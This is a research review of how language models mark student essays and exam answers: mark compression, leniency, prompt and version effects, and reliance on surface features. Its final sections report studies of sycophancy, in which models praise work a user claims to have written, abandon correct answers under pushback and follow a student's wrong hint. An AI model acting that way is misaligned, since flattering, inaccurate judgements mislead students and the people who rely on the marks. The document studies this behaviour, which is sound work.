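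A second independent human mark allows a better test. Sunkavalli had two marks for each of the school essays in English, so he could group the essays by the first rater's score and measure the models' errors against the second rater's. A mistake by the first rater may put an essay in the wrong group, but it no longer affects the score the models are compared with. An error-free marker would show no trend from the weakest group to the strongest.

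Compression still appeared in this test on two of the four essay sets. On both, all eleven models became harsher relative to the second rater as quality rose. The median slope was −0.72 on the set with a 5-point score range and −3.28 on the set with a 12-point range. As a control, Sunkavalli compared the two raters with each other in the same way and found the opposite trend, so chance errors in the sorting could not have produced the models' pattern. The third set showed no compression. On the fourth, which consists of long narratives, the trend reversed, with a median slope of +2.04 on a 25-point range.

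Sunkavalli's Brazilian essays had no second rater. On a 1,000-point scale, the models' scores averaged 62 points above the human score for the weakest fifth of essays and 216 below it for the strongest fifth. Sunkavalli treats both figures as upper bounds because regression to the mean has inflated them.

The same caution applies to Mathew and colleagues, who found that GPT and Llama models generally compressed the scale on school essays and on essays by undergraduates learning English. They sorted essays by one rater's score and measured the models' difference from that same score. Repeating the analysis with the second rater's scores gave a similar pattern but had the same problem, because one rater's score still served both purposes. The models' own limitations probably contributed to the compression as well, since no model exceeded a QWK of 0.30 with either rater of the school essays,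 while the two raters had a QWK of 0.72 with each other.

Their results also show that a model can compress its marks without being generous to weak work. On one school task, GPT-3.5, GPT-4.1 and two of the Llama models gave the lowest-scoring essays roughly the same marks as the raters did, and differed from them mostly on higher-scoring essays. GPT-5 mini, however, over-marked the weakest essays. A harsh model that compresses its marks may mark weak students about right and strong students too low.

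### Why might a marker pull marks towards the average?

One possible explanation is that bunching is the best policy for a marker with weak evidence. Suppose the true marks in a cohort have mean μ and variance σ². The marker does not see an essay's true mark T, only an indication of it, x, whose error has variance ν². The marker wants the mark m that makes the expected squared error, E[(m − T)² | x], as small as possible. Setting the derivative, 2(m − E[T | x]), to zero gives m = E[T | x], which is the average true mark of all essays that look like this one. If the true marks and the errors both follow normal curves, this becomes

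m = μ + k(x − μ), where k = σ² / (σ² + ν²).

The factor k lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks as the evidence gets worse. Suppose a cohort has a mean of 63, and the true marks and the errors in the evidence both have a standard deviation of 8. Then k is 0.5, so an essay that deserves 47 receives 55 on average, and one that deserves 79 receives 71. Marking on the evidence alone would give a mean squared error of 64. Halving every distance from the average reduces that to 32, which makes the marks more accurate overall, but it is unfair to everyone at the top because their marks are too low on average.

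Nobody has shown that language models mark in this way, and developers train them mainly to predict text, not to minimise errors in marks. The UK results also do not fit the theory well. If a marker minimises squared error, its spread ratio should equal the correlation between its marks and the human ones. Gemini's spread ratio at Cambridge was 0.46 and its rank correlation was 0.58, so its marks were somewhat more bunched than the theory predicts. Claude's figures at Nottingham were 0.83 and 0.46, so its marks were spread nearly twice as widely as the theory predicts, and poor ranking was a bigger problem than bunching.

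A simpler possibility is that models have picked up an idea of a typical mark from their training text and stay close to it. Corsi and colleagues describe the compression as a pull towards a learned prior, an expectation formed before the model reads the essay. The same pattern appears outside student work. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) cites several studies in which models avoided extreme ratings, mostly when judging summaries, dialogue and how well a system had followed instructions.

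### What do the marks reward?

If a model cannot judge an argument well, its marks may depend more on features that are easy to detect. Corsi and colleagues measured 33 features of each assignment, including vocabulary range, sentence length, connecting words, spelling errors and word count. The examiners' marks correlated reliably with five of them: the use of uncommon words, two readability scores, and the numbers of grammar and spelling errors. The combined machine marks correlated with 20 of the features, in the same direction as the human marks but usually more strongly.

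The researchers then condensed the features into six components and used them, together with the university, to predict the marks. These predictors explained 11.1% of the variation in human marks and 32.0% to 36.5% of the variation in each model's marks. Part of the gap exists because human marks contain more random error, which no feature can predict. If human marks had a reliability of 0.6, the features would explain about 18.5% of the variation in true scores, and the models' figures would be about twice the human figure instead of three times. Random error also makes it harder for a correlation with human marks to count as reliable, so the contrast between 20 features and five exaggerates the difference.

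The contrast also varied by university. The machine correlations were larger than the human ones for 29 of the 33 features at Manchester Metropolitan and 27 at Cambridge, but for only 14 at Nottingham.

Examiners, like the models, gave more marks to long, informative work. In OPRAISE's full analysis, the component for length and density of information was the strongest predictor of both sets of marks, with a coefficient of 0.98 marks for examiners and 0.84 for the combined models. In May, OPRAISE had reported that the models gave higher marks to longer essays, but that language features had a broadly negligible relationship with human marks.

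The preference for complex sentences looks more specific to the models. The coefficient for sentence complexity was 0.34 for the combined models and 0.01 for the examiners. But the standard error of the examiners' coefficient was 0.17, so examiners may give complex sentences some credit that this sample was too small to detect.

When models mark school pupils' essays, they may give too little weight to length by human raters' standards. Mathew and colleagues read the essays on which humans and models disagreed most. The weak ones were often readable but short, with little support for their claims. Raters gave them very low scores, while the models scored them somewhat higher and often commented that the essay had addressed the question. This fits the finding in *Close in Order, Off in Scale* that school raters' scores depend on length more than models' scores do. The weak work most likely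 to be marked too generously is therefore a short, clear answer with hardly any argument.

The same reading suggested that models marked down top-scoring essays for small errors that raters had overlooked. An automatic language checker found at least one error, most often in spelling, in every essay that human raters gave full marks. Mathew and colleagues suggest that raters forgive such errors when the argument is well developed, but say that this cannot be tested with existing collections of essays.

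Correlations cannot show whether a feature causes a mark to change. Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, tested for a causal effect by changing the style of an answer but not its content. They wrote 60 good answers, 20 each in mathematics, Python programming and argumentative writing, then made three altered versions of each. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B marked all of them out of 10, with explicit instructions to ignore grammar, style and informal language. For the argumentative essays, the average change in the mark was as follows.

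| Change to the essay | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | −1.90 | −1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | −1.35 | −0.90 |
| Grammar errors | −0.60 | −0.30 |

Style had almost no effect in programming and little in mathematics, where a model can check whether an answer is correct. The original answers were all good, so the experiment shows that strong work can lose marks for its wording but does not show that weak work gains them. Rewriting an argument in slang may also make it less precise, so some of the loss could be deserved. Even so, two models failed to judge only content, despite clear instructions to do so, in the subject where content is hardest to verify.

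### Giving the benefit of the doubt

Weak work is often unclear, so a marker has to decide how much to assume about what the student meant. *Towards LLM-based Autograding for Short Textual Answers* (Schneider, Schenk and Niklaus, 2023) provides early evidence that models assume a lot. In the study, GPT-3.5 judged answers from a master's exam in data science with 21 students. It called most answers "good" or "very good", while the educator often gave full marks or none. It was more positive than the educator about answers in poor English, apparently because it could work out a sensible meaning where a human reader found the answer unclear.

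ChatGPT also gave credit for vaguely related material. One question asked which two of three listed factors mattered most to the rise of recent AI systems. Some students named media coverage, which was not on the list, and ChatGPT still judged their answers favourably. It also gave the same rating to two answers that were identical except for contradictory statements the researchers had added about a clustering method.

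On a German-language exam in information systems with 34 students, however, ChatGPT sometimes lowered its rating because of spelling and grammar. The researchers wrote their instructions in English for both exams, so they could not separate the effect of the language from that of the exam. The results for English also seem to conflict with the penalties Jadhav and colleagues found, but those were for essays. Both studies are consistent with models overlooking poor wording when a question has a definite technical answer.

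More recent models seem less generous. Donaldson, Nawaz and colleagues (2026), in *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education*, had models mark answers to 18 undergraduate physics questions using a formal mark scheme. The models they tested in March 2025, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, systematically gave too many marks. The researchers repeated the marking in January 2026 with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, and found much less over-marking. The newer models still had difficulty awarding partial credit for flawed or incomplete reasoning, which is how most weak answers earn their marks.

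A Greek example in *Pass or Fail?* (2026) shows how the error can arise. An exam question asked which word in an ancient text a pronoun referred to. The answer got the pronoun wrong and explained the surrounding passage instead. Gemma 3 27B, which marked the answer, detected that it had not addressed the grammatical point but gave it partial credit for the attempt to explain the context.

Giving an answer the benefit of the doubt is not always clearly a mistake. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes a Thai bar exam answer that reached the right conclusions and reasoned about good faith, but did not name the section of the law that creates the exception. One examiner treated the omission as decisive and gave the answer 1, while two others gave it 7 and 8. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.4 Pro all gave marks in between. Each named the missing section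 in its explanation and credited the candidate's reasoning. A strict examiner would say that the models had supplied the law for the candidate, but two of the three human examiners gave higher marks than the models did.

### Do models prefer machine-written text?

Other language models wrote the student answers in the Greek example and in most of the physics tests, so the extra marks may not be due to leniency alone. Models may also give higher marks to writing that resembles their own. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) reviews studies that suggest this. One found that essay scoring systems based on language models rated GPT's text more favourably than human writing. Another found that GPT-4 gave higher scores to text with low perplexity, meaning text whose wording a language model can easily predict. Neither result proves bias, because machine-written or predictable prose may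 also be clearer.

Human ratings help to separate a model's preferences from the quality of what it is rating. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) compared language models' ratings of feedback on student work with those of human experts. The models rated feedback they had written higher than the experts did, and feedback from teaching assistants lower. The gap could reflect a preference for familiar text, or a different view of what makes feedback useful. The models also disagreed with the experts when they judged only the assistants' comments, rating two assistants about equally although the experts thought one was much better.

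The clearest evidence comes from recruitment. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) found that models favoured résumés they had written over ones written by people, even after the researchers controlled for content quality. The preference was stronger in larger models. Résumés are short and formulaic, so the effect may be smaller in a 1,500-word essay. If it carries over, a student could gain marks by having a chatbot reword a thin argument without improving it. A direct test would have examiners and models mark the same essays before and after the rewording, and compare how much each group's marks rose.

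## What makes the same model mark more generously or more harshly?

A model's marks can rise or fall when a user changes the instructions, leaves out the official answer, switches to a newer version or marks a whole class in one chat. Most of these changes don't consistently make the marking harsher or more generous. An instruction that makes a model far too harsh on one exam can make it more accurate on another.

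### Orders to be strict

Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026), in *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, had models mark a computer vision exam that 570 university students had taken. The questions asked for code and were worth 35 points in total. Two human graders marked each submission independently, and the researchers compared the models' marks with the average of the two. They tested 171 combinations of model, instructions and settings. The standard prompt contained the question, the rubric, an official solution, a list of points for each part, the student's code and an instruction to act as "a strict but fair teaching assistant".

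Gemini 3 Flash did best, with a mean absolute error of 1.64 points against the average of the two graders' marks, while the graders differed from each other by 2.61 points on average. That comparison favours the model, because averaging two graders' marks cancels some of their errors. But Gemini's marks were also 0.54 points closer, on average, to a single grader's than the two graders' were to each other.

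The researchers then replaced the "strict but fair" line with three sentences. They called the model a harsh teaching assistant, told it to award the minimum defensible score for incomplete, faulty or off-rubric work, and added, "Never give partial credit if the task does not run correctly." With these instructions, 14 of 17 open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) had errors of at least 8 points, about three times the gap between the human graders. The closed models also became less accurate, but their errors stayed below 8 points.

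| Model | Average error, standard prompt | Average error, strict preamble |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (closed) | 1.86 | 2.75 |
| GPT-5.5 (closed) | 2.43 | 4.43 |
| Claude Opus 5 (closed) | 3.54 | 5.17 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 3.14 | 3.78 |
| GLM-4-32B | 2.85 | 9.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.52 | 13.52 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 3.51 | 24.52 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 3.66 | 26.03 |

A marker who gave every student zero would have an error of about 26 points, and that is practically what Mistral Small did.

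Most of the error came from the two orders about credit, a ban on partial credit and an order to award the minimum, rather than from the harsh tone. When the researchers called the assistant fair but kept both orders, Mistral Small's error was still 25.05 points. The ban on partial credit alone made Mistral Small and Llama 3.1 8B give zeros. For Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the order to award the minimum caused more error than the ban did. Two other preambles included a request for rigour or exactness but neither order, and each caused errors of 8 points or more in only two of 13 models.

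The ban was also hard to apply. The models did not run the code, and the researchers had removed the saved output from the students' files, so a model had to judge whether a program worked by reading the code. In one case, both graders had given a student's first answer 12 out of 12. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B gave it 0, although the model's written explanation listed parts worth 10 points.

One possible explanation is that the ban conflicts with a rubric that awards partial credit. But when the researchers removed the list of points for each part, which should have eased the conflict, errors rose in all five models.

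On a machine-learning exam that 1,038 students had taken in another course, the same preamble made ten of the 17 open-weight models less accurate and seven more accurate. With the standard prompt, 15 of the 17 had marked this exam too generously, so the added severity cancelled part of their error. A model's leniency can change greatly with the exam. On a sample of students from each course, Llama 3.1 8B gave an average of 19.8 on the first exam, where the graders gave 25.3, and 40.5 on the second, where they gave 30.9.

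Telling a model to be lenient has effects that are just as unpredictable. The instruction cut GPT-5.4's error on the first exam from 4.69 to 2.69 points, because the model had been marking too low. On the second exam, the same instruction raised the error from 4.30 to 8.30 points, nearly all of it from over-marking.

### Tone and detail in the rubric

Rewording the rubric can also shift marks. In *The Effect of Rubric Language on Essay Scoring Accuracy in LLMs*, Pol and Xie (2025) used ten US history essays that experts had marked from 0 to 6 for the Advanced Placement programme, which offers university-level exams to American school pupils. They wrote two new versions of the official rubric, one in affirming language and one that stressed what an essay lacked. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash marked the essays with all three versions.

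With the original rubric, about 74% of the models' scores matched the experts' exactly. The models' scores averaged 0.2 points above the experts' with the positive version and 1.2 points below with the negative version. The 1.2-point gap is a fifth of the scale, but ten essays are too few to estimate it well. The researchers used software to check that the rewording kept the meaning, but this kind of check compares the overall similarity of two passages, so it could miss a small change that makes a point harder to earn.

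Adding detail to a rubric can move marks in either direction. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) tested five open-weight models on nearly 40,000 essays from three public collections. It compared the full rubric with a short prompt that gave little more than the scale and the names of any criteria. All five models marked more harshly than people in every test.

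The full rubric made every model less harsh on essays by US school pupils, which received one overall mark from 1 to 6. Llama 3.1 70B's signed bias went from −0.39 to −0.05. The full rubric made every model harsher on essays by learners of English, which received separate marks from 1 to 5 for content, organisation and language. Llama's bias there went from −0.19 to −0.34. Results were mixed for the third collection, which had six criteria. Both the essays and the number of criteria differed between collections, so the comparison does not show which of the two reversed the effect.

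Corsi and colleagues had each model mark 146 psychology assignments with each of 27 prompts. The prompts covered every combination of rubric (none, a summary or the full text), information about past marks and marking procedure.

The full rubric increased Gemini 3 Flash's mean absolute error by 1.26 marks and made practically no difference to GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6. Lundgren, by contrast, found that a grid of criteria removed most of GPT-4's leniency. The other three models already marked slightly too low on average, so there was no general leniency for a rubric to remove.

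Information about past marks reduced the errors of Claude and Gemini by almost half a mark each. It did not make GPT-5.4 more accurate, and it lowered that model's marks by 0.9 on average when they were already too low.

Adding the warning about bunching improved none of the three. It lowered Claude's marks by a further 0.32 and GPT-5.4's by 0.22, and made Claude less accurate. GPT-5.4's most accurate prompt contained the warning, but on average across the prompts the warning did not help. This is likely because a general warning doesn't indicate which essays deserve higher or lower marks.

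The best procedure also depended on the model. Claude was most accurate when it chose a degree class before a mark, and Gemini was most accurate when it judged each criterion first. No procedure was reliably better for GPT-5.4. Root mean squared error differed between a model's best and worst prompts by 3.3 marks for Gemini, 1.2 for Claude and 0.7 for GPT-5.4.

A poorly chosen combination of model and prompt can produce larger errors than giving every essay the cohort's average mark. *Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Essay Scoring is Model-Specific*, an earlier analysis of the same experiment by Corsi, Marcoci and colleagues, calculated the error from using the average mark. At one university this was 6.95 marks, compared with 5.84 for the best combination and 10.94 for the worst. The worst combination did worse than the average mark at all three universities, although picking the extremes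 from so many combinations exaggerates the gap between best and worst.

The best prompt also differed between universities. Gemini was most accurate overall without a rubric, but its best prompt at Cambridge included the full rubric. This difference could be chance, because the comparison included only 27 Cambridge assignments. A department would need a larger sample of its own marked work to find out which prompt works best for it.

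### With and without the official answer

Giving a model the official answer usually makes it stricter, and this effect is more consistent than that of a rubric's wording. On the computer vision exam, Gemini Flash-Lite marked 1.78 points too low with the official solution and 3.30 points too high without it.

Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, also found that models marked more generously with less guidance, using questions from Taiwanese national exams. Removing the criteria and level descriptions but keeping the official answer raised marks by only 1.6% of the points available. Removing the official answer as well raised them by 7.4% and made the models agree less with one another. Language models wrote all the answers and no human marked them, so the experiment can't show which marks were right.

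*LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of models marking wrong answers more generously when they lack the official solution. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 marked 1,151 answers to school and textbook physics questions. Without the official solution, all five gave full marks to 13 answers that human markers had given zero. These answers typically had sensible units and a plausible but wrong number. With the solution, only two such cases remained.

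The opposite mistake became slightly more common, with answers that received full marks from humans but zero from all five models rising from nine to 12. Some of these answers differed from the official one only in rounding or wording. An official answer helps a model catch a plausible error, but the model may also apply it too literally.

Models mark much less accurately with a wrong official solution than with none. When Yeadon and colleagues supplied corrupted solutions, for example with a number ten times too large, the average error of the five models' combined marks was 31.6% of the marks available, compared with 12.7% without a solution. A mistake in a mark scheme could therefore lead models to deduct marks from students who answered correctly.

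### Structured questions, essays and plots

Yeadon and colleagues also compared three types of work within one subject: structured questions with definite answers, essays, and graphs from a laboratory skills course. Each essay script contained five essays of about 300 words, on topics such as interpretations of quantum mechanics. All five models marked the questions and essays, and the three that accepted images also marked the graphs.

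| Work | Who wrote it | Rank correlation with human marks | Average error, % of marks available |
|---|---|---|---|
| University exam questions, no solution | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 0.61 to 0.69 | 20–25 |
| School and textbook questions, no solution | GPT-3.5 | 0.72 to 0.85 | 9–19 |
| The same questions, with solution | GPT-3.5 | 0.82 to 0.89 | 7–11 |
| Essays, no mark scheme | students and AI | −0.01 to 0.15 | 10–25 |
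| Essays, with mark scheme and marked examples | students and AI | −0.02 to 0.11 | 3–6 |
| Plots | students and AI | 0.84 to 0.91 | 6–10 |

The models marked plots slightly more harshly than the human markers did, averaging 72.2% compared with 76.8%. On essays without a mark scheme, the gap was more than a degree class, with the models averaging 52.4 and the humans 66.3.

Adding the mark scheme that the human markers had used raised the essay average by only 1.2 marks. Adding five scripts with their human marks as anchor essays raised the average to 64.0. The anchors corrected the overall level of the marks but did not improve the ranking of the essays. They also reduced the standard deviation of the models' marks from 9.8 to 4.3, below the human markers' 6.1.

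With the anchors, the five models' combined marks were 3.2 marks from the average of the five human markers, who differed from each other by 6.8. This is weak evidence that the models marked accurately, because the human average hardly varied from script to script. A rough calculation from the spread and reliability of the human marks suggests that giving every script the same average mark would have produced a smaller error, about 2.3.

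The poor ranking is hard to blame on the models, because the human markers' rankings had an average correlation of just 0.05 with one another. With so little agreement, even an error-free marker would probably correlate at only about 0.4 with the average of all five. The experiment provides good evidence that the models marked these essays harshly, but little evidence of how well they judged them.

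The results for structured questions may also be better than they would be in a real class, because AI systems wrote all the answers. Students make different mistakes and may use methods from the course that a model would not predict.

The models favoured student essays over machine-written ones. They gave the AI essays lower marks in nearly every condition, while human markers gave student and AI essays almost the same average marks, 66.2 and 66.4.

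### New versions of a model

Upgrading the model can change a department's marks even if the prompt, rubric and assignments stay the same. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the same Brazilian practice essays, and the average mark changed reliably in every pair. Four of the pairs can also be compared on the English school essays in ASAP.

| Change of model | Brazilian essays, points out of 1,000 | English essays, % of the score range |
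|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | +3.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | −0.6 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | +10.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | −2.0 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was much harsher than 4.5 on the Brazilian essays but slightly more lenient on the English ones, so a school cannot assume that an upgrade will affect its marks as it affected another school's. The small differences in English are less certain, because rewording the English guide changed how the models compared in severity.

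If a school marked practice essays with Sonnet 4.5 in autumn and Sonnet 4.6 in spring, the average would fall by 133 points, or 0.74 standard deviations of the human marks, even if the students' writing had not changed. Assuming marks follow a normal curve, a student who was exactly average in autumn would seem to have dropped to about the 23rd percentile, and the school might conclude that its teaching had failed. Upgrading from Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite would instead inflate marks by 125 points.

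Marks dropped between the two versions of Sonnet, but their correlation with human marks rose slightly, from 0.51 to 0.53, so correlation would not have revealed the drop. QWK fell from 0.36 to 0.25, which would have shown that something had changed, but not that the marks had become harsher.

Sunkavalli used all the models through one online service, so changes in the service's software may have contributed to the shifts. Random variation between runs is an unlikely cause, because changing temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, moved each model's average by no more than 9 points.

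### Stronger models and more reasoning

A more capable model is not necessarily more lenient or more severe. Lin had GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 mark the same answers at low, medium and high reasoning effort, the setting for how much a model works through a problem before replying. The extra effort changed the average mark by at most 0.6% of the points available. The stronger GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 gave average marks of 84.5% to 86.7%, and the cheaper models gave 86.2% to 88.9%.

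These similar results depended on the models having the official answers. Without them, the models' marks moved away from the ones they had given with the full rubric, though less so at higher effort. The AI-written answers were also mostly good, with each model's answers averaging between 79% and 93%. Students' work would include more of the weak and partly correct answers that markers tend to disagree on.

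Kucia and colleagues used essays by real students and found larger differences between models, but no steady trend with size. They tested versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, 70 billion and 405 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). On the US school essays with the short prompt, the bias was −0.66 for the 8-billion version, −0.39 for the 70-billion version and −0.62 for the 405-billion version. The 70-billion version was also closest to the human average on the other two essay collections.

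Some evidence suggests that reasoning improves models' accuracy on student work. On the computer vision exam, Gemini Flash-Lite had a much larger error than Gemini 3 Flash, but letting it reason before marking closed about three-quarters of the gap. *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (2026) also found that accuracy rose with the level of reasoning when models judged from a conversation whether a student had understood a point. Neither result shows that reasoning generally raises or lowers marks.

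### Earlier marking in the same conversation

In the bioscience experiment by Kay and colleagues, GPT-5.1's average mark rose by 10.9 when all the essays were in one chat. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading*, similarly had Grok 4.1 Fast grade 50 graduate students' reports on software engineering papers, first separately and then in sequence, with all the earlier reports and grades still in the conversation.

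The history reliably changed the grades, although Zhou and colleagues do not report whether they went up or down. It also changed the ranking. On a consistency measure where 1 is perfect, the grades with and without history scored 0.37 when the model graded the files in alphabetical order and 0.51 in reverse order. Repeated runs without history scored at least 0.67.

The model seemed to identify weak work better when it graded each report separately. It put 42% of the reports with low human grades in its bottom fifth when it graded them separately, and 33% or 25% when it kept the history. But the sample probably contained only about 12 such reports, so the gap is one or two reports.

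*Judged in Company* (2026) reports that when a prompt contains several items, such as students' short science answers, the model's verdict on each depends on the others. Scores from an earlier round may also affect marking. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) concluded that an earlier score compromised the independence of the next, though it tested general model output, not student work.

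It is unclear whether conversation history generally makes marking more generous. In *AMEL* (2026), three small models answered a series of yes-or-no questions in one conversation. When questions that called for "yes" alternated with ones that called for "no", the models' answers shifted towards "no" overall. This is the opposite of the rise in bioscience marks, but the task was much simpler and did not involve student work.

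Grading during a conversation with the student can also make a model more lenient. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) describes an exam in which students answered questions in a chat while GPT-5.2 graded them step by step. When Claude Fable 5 later graded the finished transcripts, only 35% of its grades matched the originals. Regrading the transcripts with GPT-5.2 showed that the difference came from the procedure, not the model. During the exam, GPT-5.2 had awarded the top grade too easily, apparently because it gave too much credit for points that students made only after detailed follow-up questions.

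How much credit such points deserve is partly a matter of judgement. The two researchers who ran the study regraded ten transcripts without seeing the machine's grades, and agreed exactly on six. One was more generous than both models that had graded the finished transcripts, while the other, who had written the rubric, was stricter.

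## Does it matter what students say about their own work?

What students say about their work can change a language model's comments on it, and can lead the model to accept a wrong answer. There is much less evidence that such remarks change marks. Most of the experiments are about chats, where a student who pastes in a draft may add that they wrote it, are pleased with it or need a pass. When a university uses a model to mark submitted work, remarks like these reach the model only if the student has put them in the file.

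### How training can make models agreeable

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to give users the responses they seem to want at the expense of accuracy, so agreeing with a student who is right is not sycophantic.

Training on human preferences is one likely source of sycophancy. Raters see two replies to the same message and choose the one they prefer. Developers train a preference model to predict these choices, then adjust the chatbot so that its replies score highly on that model. If raters tend to choose replies that agree with the user, the chatbot can learn to agree even when the user is wrong.

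Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for this tendency in 15,000 pairs of replies from a collection that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, had built for such training. GPT-4 compared the two replies in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful and which was closer to the user's views. The researchers then used the features to predict the rater's choice:

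P(A preferred to B) = σ(Σ αᵢφᵢ)

Here φᵢ is 1 if reply A has more of feature i, −1 if reply B has more, and 0 if they are equal. The weight αᵢ is the feature's influence on raters, and σ is the logistic function, which turns the sum into a probability. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of raters' choices. But no single feature changed the probability by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful replies.

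In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) compared how agreeable raters' preferred and rejected replies were. They found that raters' preference for agreement is weak and varies between collections.

| Collection | Preferred reply more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's collection, paid raters | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
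| Chatbot Arena, votes from the public | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment, raters in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Raters often preferred agreement most strongly when the user was right, so they were not simply rewarding flattery. In one of the exceptions, Chatbot Arena users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, and the more agreeable reply won 23.4 percentage points more often than it lost. Even if most of the agreement in a set of preference data is deserved, training on it could teach a model to agree more broadly.

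Developers also use language models in place of human raters, and the instructions for these judges can reward agreement by accident. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write judging criteria for values such as supportiveness and empathy, without mentioning sycophancy. The criteria for supportiveness rewarded replies to users that "validate their views" and penalised replies that challenged them. The researchers then trained a small Llama model on scores from judges that used such criteria.

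After 1,000 training steps, the model agreed when it should not have in 39.9% of tests if the criteria stressed the value, and in 36.9% if they stressed its opposite. Training widened this gap, which had been 0.3 percentage points after ten steps. However, the researchers had chosen 20 values that were likely to have this effect. Another test with 20 values picked at random gave mixed results.

### "I wrote this"

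Sharma and colleagues also ran the best-known test of whether a user's remarks change feedback. They asked five assistants (Claude 1.3, Claude 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B) to comment on mathematics solutions, arguments and poems, then repeated each request with an added sentence in which the user claimed to like the text, dislike it, have written it or not have written it. GPT-4 judged whether the new comments were more positive than the originals.

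The assistants' comments were often more positive when the user said they liked the text or had written it, and more negative when the user said they disliked it. The experiment measured how often the comments became more positive, not by how much, and it did not involve marks. It shows that a student could get more positive comments by claiming to have written the text, but not that the student would get a higher grade.

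The same assistants also gave way when users questioned correct answers. After the user wrote "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

Developers have since replaced all five models. Newer tests show that sycophancy persists, but they use different tasks, so they don't show how much the effect of "I wrote this" has changed. *Ask Don't Tell*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, compares questions with statements that make the same claim, on topics such as hobbies and relationships. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed almost no sycophancy when they answered questions. Responses to statements scored 24 percentage points higher on the sycophancy scale, and responses to statements that began "I am convinced" scored highest. GPT-4o was notably more sycophantic than the two newer models.

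AISI did not test coursework, but if the same pattern holds there, a student would get a more critical reply to "Is my argument convincing?" than to "I'm convinced my argument works". *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) also found that six models tended to agree more with a position when the user's wording nudged them towards it. A Claude model was the least affected on each of the paper's three tasks.

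Models are more prone to sycophancy in long conversations. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in conversations where a simulated user pressed for a preferred answer over five messages. The models were sycophantic in 26% (Grok 4.6) to 64% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) of 390 scenarios, with GPT-6 Astra at 27%. The most common failure was to abandon a sound position when the user insisted but offered no new evidence, and 94% of the failures came after the first reply.

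These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because the researchers drafted two versions of each scenario and, when only one made a DeepSeek model fail, kept that one. About two-thirds of the failures were also mild, such as a single flattering clause in an otherwise sound reply. But a student who keeps arguing about a comment on an essay applies the same kind of pressure, and the model's first reply may be more reliable than its fifth.

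### Suggesting an answer

Students also ask chatbots to check answers, and just mentioning a wrong answer can make a model less accurate. In *Check My Work?*, Arvin (2025) gave five OpenAI models 14,042 multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects and worded each question in five ways. One version mentioned no answer. In two others, the student asked "Is it…?" about either the right answer or a wrong one. In the last two, the student was torn between two options, which either included the right answer or didn't.

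The smallest model, GPT-4.1 nano, was right 68% of the time when the student mentioned no answer. Its accuracy rose by up to 14.7 percentage points, to about 83%, when the student mentioned the right answer, and fell by up to 15 points, to about 53%, when the student mentioned only wrong ones. For GPT-4o, the gap between these two cases was about 8 points instead of 30.

| Model | Changed to an answer the student mentioned | Changed to another answer |
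|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.4% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.2% | 1.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10.3% | 2.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 10.8% | 2.1% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 18.8% | 2.8% |

The percentages are shares of all replies, compared with the model's answer when the student mentioned no answer. Larger models changed their answers less, but GPT-4.1 followed students more often than the older GPT-4o did. The models could reply only with a letter and couldn't work through the question first. The results may therefore overstate how easily a model that reasons before replying would change its answer.

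A suggestion from a student who has read the chapter is some evidence about the answer, so it is not always a mistake for a model to take the hint. But a student who asks for a check needs a judgement independent of their own, and the weakest students' suggestions are wrong most often.

### Pressure on a tutor

*Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) tests whether a model acting as a tutor will stand by a correction. Its benchmark consists of short dialogues in mathematics, economics, computer science and three natural sciences. In each dialogue, a simulated student states a misconception, the tutor replies, the student pushes back, and the tutor replies again. The main test used 252 misconceptions, each in nine versions that varied the student's confidence and the type of pressure. The table gives the share of final replies in which the tutor gave way.

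| Type of pressure | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Citing notes or a teacher ("my notes say I'm right") | 16.8% | 15.3% |
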